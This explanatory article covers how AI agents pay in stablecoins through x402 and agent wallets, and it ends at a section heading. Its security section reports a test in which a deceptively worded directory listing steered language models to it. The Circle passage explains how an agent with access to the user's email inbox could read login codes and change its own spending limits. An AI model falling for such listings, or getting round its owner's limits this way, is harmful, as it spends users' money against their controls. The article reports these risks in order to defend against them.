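# Stablecoin payments by AI agents, and whether an agent can hold money without a human owner

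## What a wallet is, and three meanings of holding money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions without a person approving each step. Agents now pay for data, computing time and other online services in stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. They make these payments through open protocols such as x402 and through wallets that companies sell for agents. On 9 March 2026, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote on X that very soon more AI agents than humans would be making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he wrote, as reported by Asianet Newsable.

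Armstrong reasoned that banks have to identify their customers, that software has no identity document to show, and that a crypto wallet needs only a private key. He returned to the subject in July, writing that agents will need to "hold funds and pay for things on their own", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*. Armstrong has a commercial interest in this argument, because Coinbase had launched its own wallets for agents on 11 February, as FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* pointed out.

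The claim is partly true, because a program can create a working wallet in a fraction of a second without an identity check. But ownership is a legal matter, and creating a wallet doesn't settle who owns the money in it. The part of the claim about banks is also less certain than it sounds.

### Keys, addresses and transfers

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies, so that no single firm has to run it. On Ethereum, one of the main networks for stablecoins, an ordinary account begins with a private key: a random number of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Software computes a public key from it by multiplication on an elliptic curve,

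K = k · G

where k is the private key, G is a fixed point on the curve that every user of the network shares, and the product means adding G to itself k times under the curve's own addition rule. The software then runs K through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string of fixed length, and keeps the last 20 bytes. Those 20 bytes are the address, the public label to which other people send money. The ethereum.org guide *Ethereum accounts* sets out this procedure and notes that creating an account costs nothing.

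All of this can happen on a computer with no internet connection. There are roughly 10^77 possible private keys, so two programs that choose at random will not pick the same one. No registry has to assign or approve addresses, so Armstrong is right on this point. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry researchers, lists the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency directly relevant to AI.

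Security depends on the multiplication being hard to reverse, so that anyone may see K but nobody should be able to work out k from it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so it is not public whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve signatures that blockchains use. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, but Ethereum's ordinary account keys do not use those standards.

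A transfer is a signed message. To pay a seller 5 USDC, the stablecoin that dominates agent payments, an agent's software writes a message containing the token, the seller's address, the amount and a running counter. It computes a signature from the message and the private key, then sends both the message and the signature to a node. The nodes can recover the public key from the signature and derive the address from it, which shows that the message was signed with the right key. They also check that the balance covers the amount and that the counter is the next number in the sequence, which stops anyone from replaying an old payment. If all the checks pass, they record the new balances in the next block of the ledger. Reversing a recorded payment is difficult and usually requires the recipient's cooperation.

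Nodes never check who or what made a signature. A payment is equally valid whether a finance director, a thief or a script signed it with the key. *Ethereum accounts* states the consequence: "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". For Bitcoin, Allen and colleagues describe owning a coin as being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the chain. This describes the ledger well, but it defines ownership only for people who have agreed to settle ownership without courts.

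The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines wallets as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, shows balances and signs transactions. A wallet contains no money, because the tokens are recorded on the ledger. If the wallet program crashes, any other program with the same key can still spend them. If every copy of the key is gone, the tokens remain on the ledger but nobody can spend them.

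Some accounts have no private key. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and move tokens by its own rules, and on Ethereum it has an address like any other account. It acts only when a transaction triggers it. The programmer might write a rule that lets one address withdraw up to 10 USDC a day and another that lets a second address withdraw everything at any time. Whoever has the key to the second address then has final control over the money, even though the contract's own account has no key to steal. If the programmer leaves out the second rule, the first address can still withdraw up to 10 USDC a day, but nobody has final control over the money.

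### Stablecoins, custodial accounts and identity checks

USDC is a smart contract on Ethereum, essentially a table that lists a balance for each address. A payment lowers one balance and raises another. Circle, which issues USDC, takes in dollars, creates tokens against them, keeps reserves and pays dollars back when an eligible holder returns the tokens. Unlike Bitcoin, a stablecoin therefore has a company in charge. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issues the rival token USDT, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities. A private key therefore gives its holder strong control over USDC, but the issuer can override it.

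People can keep such tokens in two ways. In a self-hosted wallet, the user holds the key and can send tokens without going through a financial firm. In a custodial account, such as one at an exchange, the firm holds the keys. It often pools many customers' tokens at a few addresses and tracks each customer's share in its own database. To send tokens, the customer asks the firm to sign the transaction.

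Custodial accounts, like bank accounts, are subject to "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require financial firms to identify their customers and verify their identities. The rules are meant to keep criminals and people under sanctions from using the financial system under false names, and to give investigators a name to start from when money is stolen or laundered. Open blockchains have no built-in identity check. NIST describes the identities on them as typically pseudonymous and not strongly tied to real-world entities, and finds such networks harder to align with strict KYC rules unless someone adds further layers. Regulators have instead focused mainly on the points where people exchange ordinary money for tokens and back.

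Armstrong's contrast between a bank account and a crypto wallet is really between custody and self-hosting, because an agent that cannot pass a bank's identity check cannot pass a crypto exchange's check either. A self-hosted wallet is free to create but starts out empty. Someone has to send it money, and the sender often bought the tokens through an account in their own name.

The claim about banks needed qualifying within a month. On 8 April 2026 Meow Technologies, a San Francisco financial technology firm, launched a service through which AI agents open US business bank accounts for their users, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*. *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*, by Meow's chief executive (Arvanaghi, 2026), describes the procedure. The agent signs up with an email address, fetches the passcode from the user's inbox,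 and submits the business's name, industry and ownership details. It then sends a link to the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the business. That person gives a Social Security number, a photograph of a driving licence and a selfie to Plaid, an outside firm that verifies their identity. Once they pass, Meow issues the agent a credential. By default the agent can read the account and prepare payments for a human to approve, but the business can let it make payments without approval, within limits.

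This is a company describing its own product, but nothing in it is technically surprising. An agent can do most of the work of opening a bank account and can run the account afterwards, but it cannot pass the identity check, even at a firm that advertises agents as "first-class operators". The first half of Armstrong's claim is true in that narrower sense.

### Three meanings of "hold"

People use the word "hold" for all of this. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International that an AI agent "can hold", and in which the business can step in. Whether the agent holds anything depends on which of the three meanings one has in mind.

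Key control is the practical power to move the funds. On a blockchain, any person or program that can use the private key has this power, and several can have it at once.

Legal title is ownership that a court would recognise. Hoppe (2026), writing for the law firm Gamma Law in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, argues that the problem with agents' wallets is that they move money "without becoming legally responsible for what they do". According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which reports the firm's analysis, an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability under current US law, because AI systems are not legal persons. A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can own things, make contracts and be sued. Responsibility for a payment must therefore fall on a user,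 a developer, a platform operator or some other legal person. This is a law firm's reading, not a court ruling, and it leaves open which of them owns the tokens in a given wallet.

The customer of record is the person or company that a financial firm has identified and recorded as the holder of an account, though the legal definition of a customer is more technical. A self-hosted wallet need not have a customer of record.

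A small case shows how the three come apart. A company opens an account at an exchange, passes the identity check, buys 100 USDC and withdraws the tokens to a new address. The private key to that address sits on a server where the company's agent can use it to pay for data. The agent now has key control. The company has title, since it paid for the tokens and gave them to nobody. The exchange has the company on file as its customer and knows which address it sent the tokens to, but for the address itself no firm has a customer of record. Small changes to the story move one answer and leave the others alone:

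| What happens | Who can move the 100 USDC | Who owns it in law | Whom a firm has identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company withdraws the tokens to the agent's address | The agent, and anyone else with the key | The company | The company, at the exchange |
| The company leaves the tokens at the exchange and lets the agent order transfers | The exchange, on the agent's order | The company, subject to the exchange's terms | The company |
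| A thief copies the key from the server | The agent and the thief | The company | The company, at the exchange |
| An employee bought the tokens for the company through a personal account | The agent, and anyone else with the key | Most likely the company | The employee |

Title can also pass without a transfer on the ledger, for example when the company sells its whole business, including the tokens, to a buyer who never gets the key.

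"They can own a crypto wallet" is thus true if owning means controlling the keys. If it means holding legal title, the statement is false in US law, assuming Gamma Law is right. A self-hosted wallet avoids the question of who the customer is without answering it.

### Four grades of "without a human owner"

People who say an agent has its own money often mean that no human owns the money. This can also describe several situations, and what a creditor, a victim or a regulator could do differs a good deal between them. In the list below, "human" includes a company that humans own and run, and the example is still the 100 USDC.

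1. A human owns the funds and can take them back. The company has a copy of the key, watches the payments and can empty the address whenever it likes.
2. A human owns the funds but does not supervise. The company could still take the money back, but nobody looks, and the agent may go on paying for a service long after anyone has a use for it.
3. A human owns the funds in law but cannot reach them. Perhaps the agent's software generated the key inside a sealed part of a processor and no copy exists outside, or the tokens sit in a smart contract whose author wrote no rule for getting them out.
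4. No owner can be identified. Software spends from the address, and no contract, exchange record or server bill leads to a person.

The first three grades have the same owner but differ in how much practical power that owner keeps or uses. An agent can move from one grade to the next without any transaction, for example when the only employee with a copy of the key dies. Technical limits blur the line between the first two grades. Coinbase's wallets for agents let the user cap what the agent spends in a session, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Such a cap limits the loss even if nobody is watching.

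Unlike the other three, the fourth grade concerns what outsiders can find out. On a pseudonymous ledger, an address with a hidden owner looks the same as one with no owner, so blockchain data alone cannot establish that an agent's money belongs to nobody. The legal difficulty arises in either case. Allen and colleagues observe that if no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear who would face enforcement under rules that depend on identifying an operator.

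Armstrong's sense of "own a crypto wallet" could cover an agent in any of the four grades. Which of the grades exist today, and how much money is in them?

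## How an x402 payment works

An outsider who wants to place a working agent in one of these grades has to start from the traces its payments leave. Many agent payments follow x402, a set of rules for attaching a payment to an ordinary web request. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402 has by far the most traffic of the protocols built for agent payments.

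x402 is named after status code 402 in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to communicate with web servers. Every HTTP reply carries a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The designers of HTTP reserved 402 for "Payment Required" but never standardised its use. Coinbase used the code in the first version of x402, released in May 2025. The current version dates from 11 December 2025, when Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson published *Introducing x402 V2*.

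### One search, message by message

Three programs take part in a typical payment. The client is the buyer's software, here an AI agent. The resource server belongs to the seller. The facilitator is a service that checks the signed payment for the seller and submits it to the blockchain. Suppose the seller charges $0.01 per database search and wants to be paid in USDC on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. The payment details travel in headers, labelled lines sent with a web message but separate from its content.

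1. **Request.** The agent's software asks for the search, with no payment attached.
2. **Terms.** The server replies with status 402 and a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header. The header lists one or more ways to pay, each with a network, a token, an amount, the seller's address and a time limit.
3. **Signed payment.** The agent's software picks one of the options, signs a matching payment and sends the request again with the signed data in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header. No money has moved yet.
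4. **Verification.** The server passes the signed data and its own terms to the facilitator. The facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window, compares the payment with the terms, and simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
5. **Work.** If the payment passes, the server runs the search but holds back the results.
6. **Settlement.** The server asks the facilitator to collect. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, waits for confirmation and reports back.
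7. **Delivery.** The server returns the results with status 200, which means success, and a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header that identifies the blockchain transaction. If settlement failed, the agent gets another 402 and an error message instead.

A price of one cent appears in the terms as 10000 because the USDC contract keeps balances in whole millionths of a dollar (0.01 × 10^6 = 10,000). The whole exchange takes seconds and needs no human approval, according to Base's *pay for services with x402*.

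x402's *Facilitator* and Coinbase's *How x402 works* both give this order, in which the server does the work before it collects the money. The reason, as Wang, Yang and colleagues explain in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), is that nobody can reverse a settled payment the way a card company can. The server therefore makes sure it can deliver before it charges, and the buyer doesn't pay for a search that crashes. The seller, on the other hand, spends computing time on a payment that may still fail.

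Older code and much of the research on x402 use the names from version 1. In that version, the server put its terms in the body of the 402 reply, the client paid with an X-PAYMENT header, and the confirmation came back as X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE. In version 2, Reppel and colleagues moved everything into headers so that the seller could use the body of the reply for other things, such as a page for human visitors. Verges's *Support for x402 protocol v2* matches the old names to the new ones.

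### What the agent signs

The payer of an ordinary transfer pays a network fee, called gas. On Ethereum and Base, gas must be paid in ether, so an agent that held only USDC could not make such a transfer.

x402's basic payment on these networks avoids the problem with an Ethereum standard, EIP-3009, that the USDC contract supports. The agent signs an authorisation and someone else submits it, paying the gas. The x402 specification lists seven pieces of data:

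| Field | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| from | The agent's address | Charging some other address |
| to | The seller's address | Sending the money elsewhere |
| value | 10000 | Taking more than one cent |
| validAfter | The time at which the authorisation starts to count | Collecting too early |
| validBefore | The time at which it expires, about a minute later | Collecting on an old authorisation that the payer has forgotten |
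| nonce | A random number of 32 bytes | Collecting twice, because the USDC contract records each nonce and rejects it the next time |
| signature | A number computed from the other six fields and the private key | Paying without the key, or changing any field after signing |

The signature also covers the token contract and the network, so nobody can use an authorisation for USDC on Base to collect payment on another blockchain. In the specification's example, the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds.

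The nonce serves the same purpose as the running counter in an ordinary transfer, but because nonces are random, payments don't have to be processed in order, as they do with a counter, where number 8 has to wait for number 7. An agent can therefore sign twenty payments to twenty sellers at once, and the network can process them as they arrive.

On Solana, the other main network for x402, the client signs a complete transaction and the facilitator adds its own signature as the fee payer. This gives the facilitator more work, because it has to check that the client hasn't included an instruction that spends the facilitator's money.

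### What the facilitator can do with the money

The facilitator pays the network fee and may charge the seller for its service. Wang and colleagues measured about 119 million x402 transactions on Base and Solana, with fees totaling just over $202,000, or roughly 0.17 cents per transaction. That is about a sixth of the price of a one-cent search.

The facilitator cannot take the money for itself or raise the amount, because any change to the "to" or "value" field makes the signature invalid. It also doesn't hold the money in between, because the USDC contract lowers the agent's balance and raises the seller's in a single step. x402's documentation states that the facilitator is not a custodian, and the way the basic payment works supports this.

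But the facilitator controls whether and when it submits a payment. It can refuse a payer, for example after screening the address against a sanctions list, though the seller can use another facilitator or deal with the blockchain directly. If the facilitator wrongly reports that a payment has settled, the seller hands over the goods without being paid. The seller therefore has to trust the facilitator much more than the buyer has to.

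Anyone who has seen the signed data can submit the payment, not just the facilitator. EIP-3009 offers two ways to collect on an authorisation, and x402 uses the one that allows this. The money still goes to the seller, but the security studies below show that the buyer may not get the goods.

### An address and a signature, but no name

All of these messages identify the payer only by a blockchain address and a signature. The "payer" field in the facilitator's and server's replies also contains an address. No field of the basic payment requires a name, email address, country or account number. There is also no field for whether the payer is a human or a program; the x402 specification defines the client as any application or agent that requests access.

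x402 deliberately requires no account. The companies behind it present it as a way around the registration forms that stop software from buying things. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other firms, tells its developers that clients need "no accounts, credentials, or session tokens".

A valid x402 payment shows the seller that someone who controls the paying address's key signed it, but not who has legal title to the tokens or whether any firm has a customer of record for that address.

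Sellers can learn more about the payer, but only from outside the payment itself. A server normally sees the IP address a request comes from, and a seller can also require an ordinary account and password. An investigator can trace the tokens back along the ledger, perhaps to an exchange that knows who withdrew them.

A server may list optional extensions in its 402 reply, each with a description of the data that belongs in it. The client copies them into the payment and may add more data. In principle, a seller could use an extension to ask for a company registration number. Sign-In-With-X, the identity feature that Reppel and colleagues announced for version 2, only lets a client prove that it controls a wallet, so that a returning buyer can fetch something it has already bought without paying again. This links visits by the same wallet but does not link the wallet to a person. Proof-of-human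 extensions attach evidence that a real person is behind the wallet, but a seller has to ask for them.

The payer's name is also missing more because of the blockchain than because of the x402 messages. Version 2 allows a currency code such as USD in place of a token, and its designers expect facilitators for bank transfers and cards. If an agent paid for the search by bank transfer, the x402 message might still contain no name, but the bank would have a named customer on record.

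### Paying for many requests at once

The payments described so far use the "exact" scheme, in which the buyer signs for a fixed price. x402 has three other schemes. Under "upto", the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller collects what the request actually cost, which suits AI services whose cost depends on the length of the answer. Under "auth-capture", a smart contract holds the money in escrow until the seller has delivered, and the money can go back to the buyer. Batch settlement is meant for agents that make many small purchases from the same seller.

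d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues announced it in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (2026) on 11 May. Their argument is about cost. An agent works in a loop of planning, acting, paying and looking at the result, and if each purchase needs its own blockchain transaction, the fees and delays grow with every round. With a price of a fraction of a cent per request, the fee could easily exceed the price.

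x402's *Batch Settlement* describes the mechanism. Suppose that the agent from the example expects to make up to a hundred searches.

1. The agent's software signs a deposit of $1, which the facilitator places in an escrow contract on the blockchain. The deposit opens a "channel" between this buyer and this seller.
2. With the first search the software sends a signed voucher for $0.01, with the second a voucher for $0.02, with the third a voucher for $0.03. Each voucher states the total owed so far and replaces the one before it.
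3. The seller's server checks the signature and the total, which takes no blockchain transaction, and returns the results at once.
4. After 37 searches the server holds a voucher for $0.37. It presents that one voucher to the escrow contract, often together with vouchers from many other buyers, and a further transaction moves the money to the seller's address.
5. The remaining $0.63 stays available for more searches or goes back to the agent's address.

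Because the vouchers are cumulative, the seller needs to keep only the latest one. If the seller has already claimed $0.20 and then presents the voucher for $0.37, it receives the $0.17 difference. By default, the buyer's software deposits five times the price of a request, or $0.05 here, and adds more when the channel runs low. The buyer's developer can set a larger deposit or a cap.

The escrow protects both parties. The seller knows that the money is there and that the buyer can't spend it elsewhere. The buyer can lose no more than the total of its vouchers. If the seller disappears, the buyer can start a withdrawal and recover the rest after a delay. In the example code, the delay is one day and the seller claims every minute. A seller who claims too rarely, or whose server loses the latest voucher in a crash, may lose money it has earned if the buyer withdraws the deposit.

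Under batching, the buyer is still identified only by an address. The buyer may assign a separate key to sign vouchers, which x402 offers for speed. An agent could therefore hold a key that spends from one channel while the key to the main wallet is kept elsewhere. The ledger shows a deposit, a claim and perhaps a refund, but not the individual purchases, so counts of x402 transactions on the blockchain will miss many purchases as batching spreads.

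### The Machine Payments Protocol, and who runs x402

The main alternative to x402 is the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. It also starts from status code 402. API Evangelist, a website that catalogues web interfaces and their standards, describes both protocols as answers to the question of what should happen when a machine requests something that costs money.

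*Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a September draft at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, appears to be the core of this protocol. The draft builds on HTTP's existing method for handling passwords and other credentials, whereas x402 adds its own headers. In that method, when a program requests a protected page, the server answers with a challenge, and the program repeats its request with credentials that meet the challenge. The draft defines a new type of challenge, "Payment", which the program meets by paying. Each payment method has a separate specification that gives it a registered name and defines the form of the payment request and proof, and the steps for verification and settlement.

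Under this design, too, whether the payer is identified depends on the payment method, not the framework. A card payment involves a customer of record at the card's issuer, while a stablecoin transfer from a self-hosted wallet may not involve one. The draft is a work in progress that expires in March 2027. Anyone may submit such drafts, so its existence doesn't mean the IETF has approved it.

x402 took a different route to becoming a shared standard. Coinbase developed it, then joined with Cloudflare to set up an independent home for it, as Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* announced. The x402 Foundation is now part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. Coinbase dates its launch to April 2026, with forty member organisations. API Evangelist gives 31 March for the charter and 14 July for the start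 of operations.

Ling and colleagues found in May 2026 that three facilitators handled 71% of x402 transactions, and Coinbase's alone handled a third. Anyone may run a facilitator, but a fault in one of these three would affect a large share of sellers.

### What the security studies found

Three groups of researchers tested x402 in 2026. Wang and colleagues examined 15 facilitators that together process 99% of x402 transactions. They had no access to the facilitators' internal code, so they sent each one valid and deliberately faulty payments and checked the responses against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the researchers traced the 49 violations they found to 31 vulnerabilities.

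Ling and colleagues looked at the official software kits developers use to build x402 services, a live AI service from the company thirdweb, and a directory of 24,875 paid resources. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent more than 25,000 payment requests, mostly on private and test blockchains, and audited three software kits and four live test services. They found 11 vulnerabilities.

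All three groups found that the main weakness is the interval between verification and settlement. Verification shows only that a payment would go through at that moment. Before settlement, the payer's balance may fall, the authorisation may expire, or another request may use up the same nonce. If any of these happens, a seller who delivered after verification goes unpaid. The official order of steps guards against this, but not all software follows it. Wang and colleagues found that one official kit, for the Python framework Flask, released the goods after verification even if settlement later failed.

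A related fault lets one payment buy several deliveries. When many copies of a paid request arrive together, each can pass verification before the first one settles. In the worst case that Li and colleagues recorded, a test service answered 248 requests in exchange for a single payment of a tenth of a cent. Ling and colleagues saw a milder form on Coinbase's own facilitator, using real USDC and a shop they had set up themselves. One payment produced two deliveries in 3 of 50 rounds. The blockchain worked correctly in both cases, because the USDC contract accepted each nonce only once. The fault was in the seller's server, which kept no record of payments it had already honoured.

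The "upto" scheme exposes sellers to more risk of nonpayment, because a signed maximum doesn't lock any money. Ling and colleagues sent thirdweb's AI service 50 requests at once against an allowance that covered only a few of them. The service answered all 50 but collected payment for only 4, losing almost 98% of the value it had delivered. In another test, the service accepted requests faster than its facilitator would settle them, and only 5 of 50 payments went through. Escrow like that used in batch settlement would deal with the overdraft in the first test, since the seller could see how much money was left in the channel.

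The signature fixes the payee and the amount but not the item bought. The payment message has a field for the resource's web address, but the signature doesn't cover it. Ling and colleagues tried using a payment for one item to buy another at the same price from the same seller, and it worked in all 100 attempts. Li and colleagues found the same gap in all three kits they audited. The seller still gets the price, so the damage is usually small. It matters more when the two items are sold under different conditions, for example when one has sold out or is open only to certain customers. Of the 868 web hosts in the directory, 38% offered several items at the same price.

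Sellers of AI services also face a pricing problem that has no software fix. Many models produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the seller bears the cost of both. Suppose the seller charges a price P that depends only on the visible answer. Depending on the hidden work, the same answer may cost the seller anything from C_min to C_max. A buyer whose request was cheap to answer overpays by the factor P / C_min. A buyer who provokes as much hidden work as possible gets it for too little, by the factor C_max / P. Ling and colleagues multiply the two:

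(P / C_min) · (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min ≥ 1 + Θ

Θ is the largest possible ratio of hidden to visible output. The price cancels out, so at least one of the two factors is √(1 + Θ) or larger, whatever the seller charges. If a model can produce eight units of hidden work for each visible unit, someone's price is wrong by a factor of at least three. The proof applies to any service that bills by visible output, but x402 sellers are especially exposed because most of them charge a fixed price per request.

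Sellers bear most of these losses. Facilitators also lose money because they pay the network fee even when a payment fails, and a hostile client can try to make them pay for expensive operations unrelated to the purchase. Wang and colleagues put the fees wasted on failed transactions at $5,800 so far. They also found less common flaws, including in some of the busiest facilitators, that could have let an attacker take a facilitator's own funds.

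A buyer can pay and get nothing. Li and colleagues submitted a payment to the blockchain themselves before the facilitator did, using signed data that an intermediary on the network path could have seen. The buyer's money moved, but the facilitator's attempt then failed because the nonce had already been used, so the server refused to deliver. Buyers can also end up at the wrong seller. Agents often find paid services through directories. When Li and colleagues added a listing with a carefully worded description to a simulated directory, three language models chose it about 70% of the time.

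It is unclear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues treat their blockchain measurements as signs of risk, not proof of attacks, and the directory figures from Ling and colleagues show how many services are exposed, not how many have lost money. Settlement failed in only about 0.02% of the transactions that Ling and colleagues examined, but this is weak reassurance because a free second delivery leaves no trace on the ledger. Prices of around a cent probably protect sellers better, since there is little to steal per request.

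The facilitators that Wang and colleagues contacted acknowledged the findings and adopted mitigations, and Coinbase also made changes. For Solana, x402's standard software now keeps a record of each payment for 120 seconds and rejects duplicates, but according to x402, sellers who settle without a facilitator have to build this protection themselves. Li and colleagues reported their findings privately to Coinbase and propose, among other measures, that servers record every payment as used before they deliver.

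Ling and colleagues built defences for sellers and facilitators that stopped all 500 attacks in their tests and added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. The defences don't prevent equally priced items from being swapped. To rule that out, the agent would have to sign a fingerprint of the request along with the payment, but the authorisation in the current specification has no field for that fingerprint.

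An x402 seller who has delivered without being paid has only the buyer's wallet address. Blocking that address achieves little, because the buyer can create another for free. A shop that loses money to a stolen card, by contrast, can turn to the card's issuer, which knows its customer.

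## Who holds the keys in agent wallets and accounts

A payment looks the same to an x402 seller whether the wallet address belongs to a key in a script on somebody's laptop or to a wallet that a large company runs for a customer it has identified. These wallets differ in who can sign, who can get the money out, and how much the provider knows about the person behind the agent.

### Agents that give orders to a custodian

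On 11 June 2026 Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets users connect an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to their existing Coinbase account. The assistant can trade in that account and can now also pay for data through x402. Coinbase said at the launch that the agent can use either the main balance or an isolated portfolio, a separate balance inside the account. Coinbase keeps the private keys, as in any custodial account. The agent only sends orders, which Coinbase's servers can carry out or reject.

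The user can cap the value of a single order and the total over any 24 hours. With caps of $100 and $300, the agent could place three $100 orders in a morning, then none until the next day. Coinbase checks the caps on its own servers, where the agent can't change them. But no cap applies until the user sets one, and the caps don't cover orders that close an existing position. A market order can also cost more than its cap, because Coinbase values it before the final price is known.

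The agent has no tool for withdrawing money, except that it can make x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each to data providers on a list that Coinbase curates. The limit applies to each payment, not the total, and Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce a session limit given to the agent as an instruction. An agent told to spend no more than 1 USDC on research could misread the instruction and make twenty payments of 5 USDC, unless another account control stopped it. These payments come out of the user's retail USDC balance, so an isolated portfolio may not limit them. The agent can also lose money by trading badly.

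The account holder can withdraw everything as usual and can revoke the agent's access in the account's security settings. Deleting the chat or the agent's installed instructions doesn't revoke that access. Coinbase also makes the account holder "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising what the agent does. The May 2024 version of Coinbase's user agreement is between Coinbase and "you", the "User" or "customer", and the agent isn't a party to it (Coinbase, 2024).

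Anchorage Digital, a crypto company whose bank has a US federal charter, launched a similar service for institutions in May 2026 and still labels it a beta. An agent can pay in stablecoins, by bank transfer or by card. Anchorage Digital's *Agentic Banking* describes a system that ties every action to a verified person, team or business. The client approves counterparties, sets spending limits and can pause an agent remotely. At the launch, the company presented the service as a way for institutions to fund and control the agents that act for them.

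Anchorage Digital's chief executive, Nathan McCauley, expects agents to become "first-class economic actors" and argues that they need their own bank accounts to receive and spend money, according to The Block's *Anchorage CEO says AI agents need bank accounts for 'The Jetsons'-like future* (2026). But the company's report, *Who Banks the Agents?*, acknowledges that an agent "cannot open an account" or pass identity checks, and quotes McCauley comparing the product to an allowance. The owner is the bank's customer, although the bank examines the agent as well.

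The report is also a sales document for bank custody. It argues that a custodian can decline a payment that breaks the rules, freeze a suspicious flow and claw back a transfer that should never have cleared. A firm that holds the keys could plausibly decline or freeze payments. Clawbacks are less plausible for stablecoins, since the same report says nobody can reverse a settled transfer. They could work for payments that have not yet settled, or for some card and bank payments.

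### Wallets whose keys sit with the provider

Coinbase began selling wallets for agents before it gave agents access to customer accounts. Its first product was AgentKit, a 2024 toolkit that developers use to build wallets into their own agents (unrelated to the product of the same name from World, an identity company). In February 2026, Coinbase released Agentic Wallets, a ready-made wallet for any agent. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) wrote that "every agent deserves a wallet" and promised a working one in under two minutes.

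Someone opens an Agentic Wallet by entering an email address and then the one-time code sent to it. The agent can then hold USDC, send it, trade it for other tokens and pay x402 sellers, all without seeing the private key. The key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure, inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The user can limit what the agent spends per transaction and per session. Coinbase also screens transfers against US sanctions lists and blocks those it considers high-risk.

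Reppel and Nickerson call these wallets "non-custodial" and speak of "true self-custody", even though the key "remains" in Coinbase's infrastructure. An article on Binance's site explains that these terms are used because the user can export the key and take it elsewhere. An exchange account doesn't allow this. But until the user exports the key, every payment requires Coinbase's hardware to be available and to sign the transaction.

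An agent with an Agentic Wallet can send the balance to another person's address, within its limits, while an agent connected to a Coinbase account through Coinbase for Agents can't. Coinbase also knows less about who is using the wallet, because it asks for only an email address to open one but requires full identification for an exchange account. The legal duty to identify customers falls mostly on firms that hold their customers' money, so providers have a commercial reason to insist that they don't hold it.

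### Circle's split keys

Circle, the issuer of USDC, backs the same claim with a different technique, which it calls "2-of-2 MPC", in its Agent Wallets. MPC stands for multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result from secret numbers without showing one another those numbers. "2-of-2" means that the key has two shares and a signature requires both.

The simplest way to split a key is addition. Let k be the private key and n the number of possible keys on the curve. One computer picks a random number k₁ and the other a random number k₂, and the key is

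k = k₁ + k₂ (mod n)

Neither computer ever learns k. Someone who steals k₁ learns nothing about k, because every value of k remains equally likely. The two computers can still work out the public key, since multiplication on the curve respects addition:

K = k · G = k₁ · G + k₂ · G

Each computer publishes its half of the sum, and anyone can add the halves and derive the address. Signing takes more work because the signature formula multiplies secret numbers. The two computers exchange disguised intermediate values to produce one ordinary signature, which the blockchain's nodes cannot distinguish from a signature made by one party.

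Circle states that the agent never sees either share, that the user keeps custody, and that Circle cannot move the funds without the user's involvement. The last claim holds if the user's share is really out of Circle's reach, because signing requires both shares. For the same reason, Circle can veto any new transaction, and it uses that veto to enforce spending limits and block payments to people under sanctions. In a two-of-three scheme, where any two of three shares can sign, the user could hold two shares and sign without Circle. Under the two-of-two scheme, a user who could no longer reach Circle would need a separate means of recovery.

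The user's "involvement" can also be as little as logging in once every 28 days with an email address and a one-time code. Circle's program stores the session's secrets in the computer's keychain, and the agent makes payments by running the program. The agent never sees a key, but it has key control in practice because it can move money within its limits until the login expires, without anyone else doing anything.

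The default limit is 100 USDC a month. Users who set their own limits must specify one each per transaction, day, week and month, and can restrict the wallet to approved recipients or smart contracts. The limits apply only to Circle's dollar and euro stablecoins, although the wallet can hold other tokens. According to Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions written for agents, an agent may read the limits freely but needs a code from a human to set or reset one.

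That safeguard depends on keeping the agent out of the user's email inbox. Circle warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the emailed login code can log in and do anything with the wallet, including changing its limits. Yet many people use agents to deal with their email, and Meow's sign-up procedure depends on their doing so. Circle also documents a login for scripts, with a setting that accepts the terms of use automatically. An agent that can read the inbox can therefore complete every step without a human.

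### Amazon's AgentCore payments

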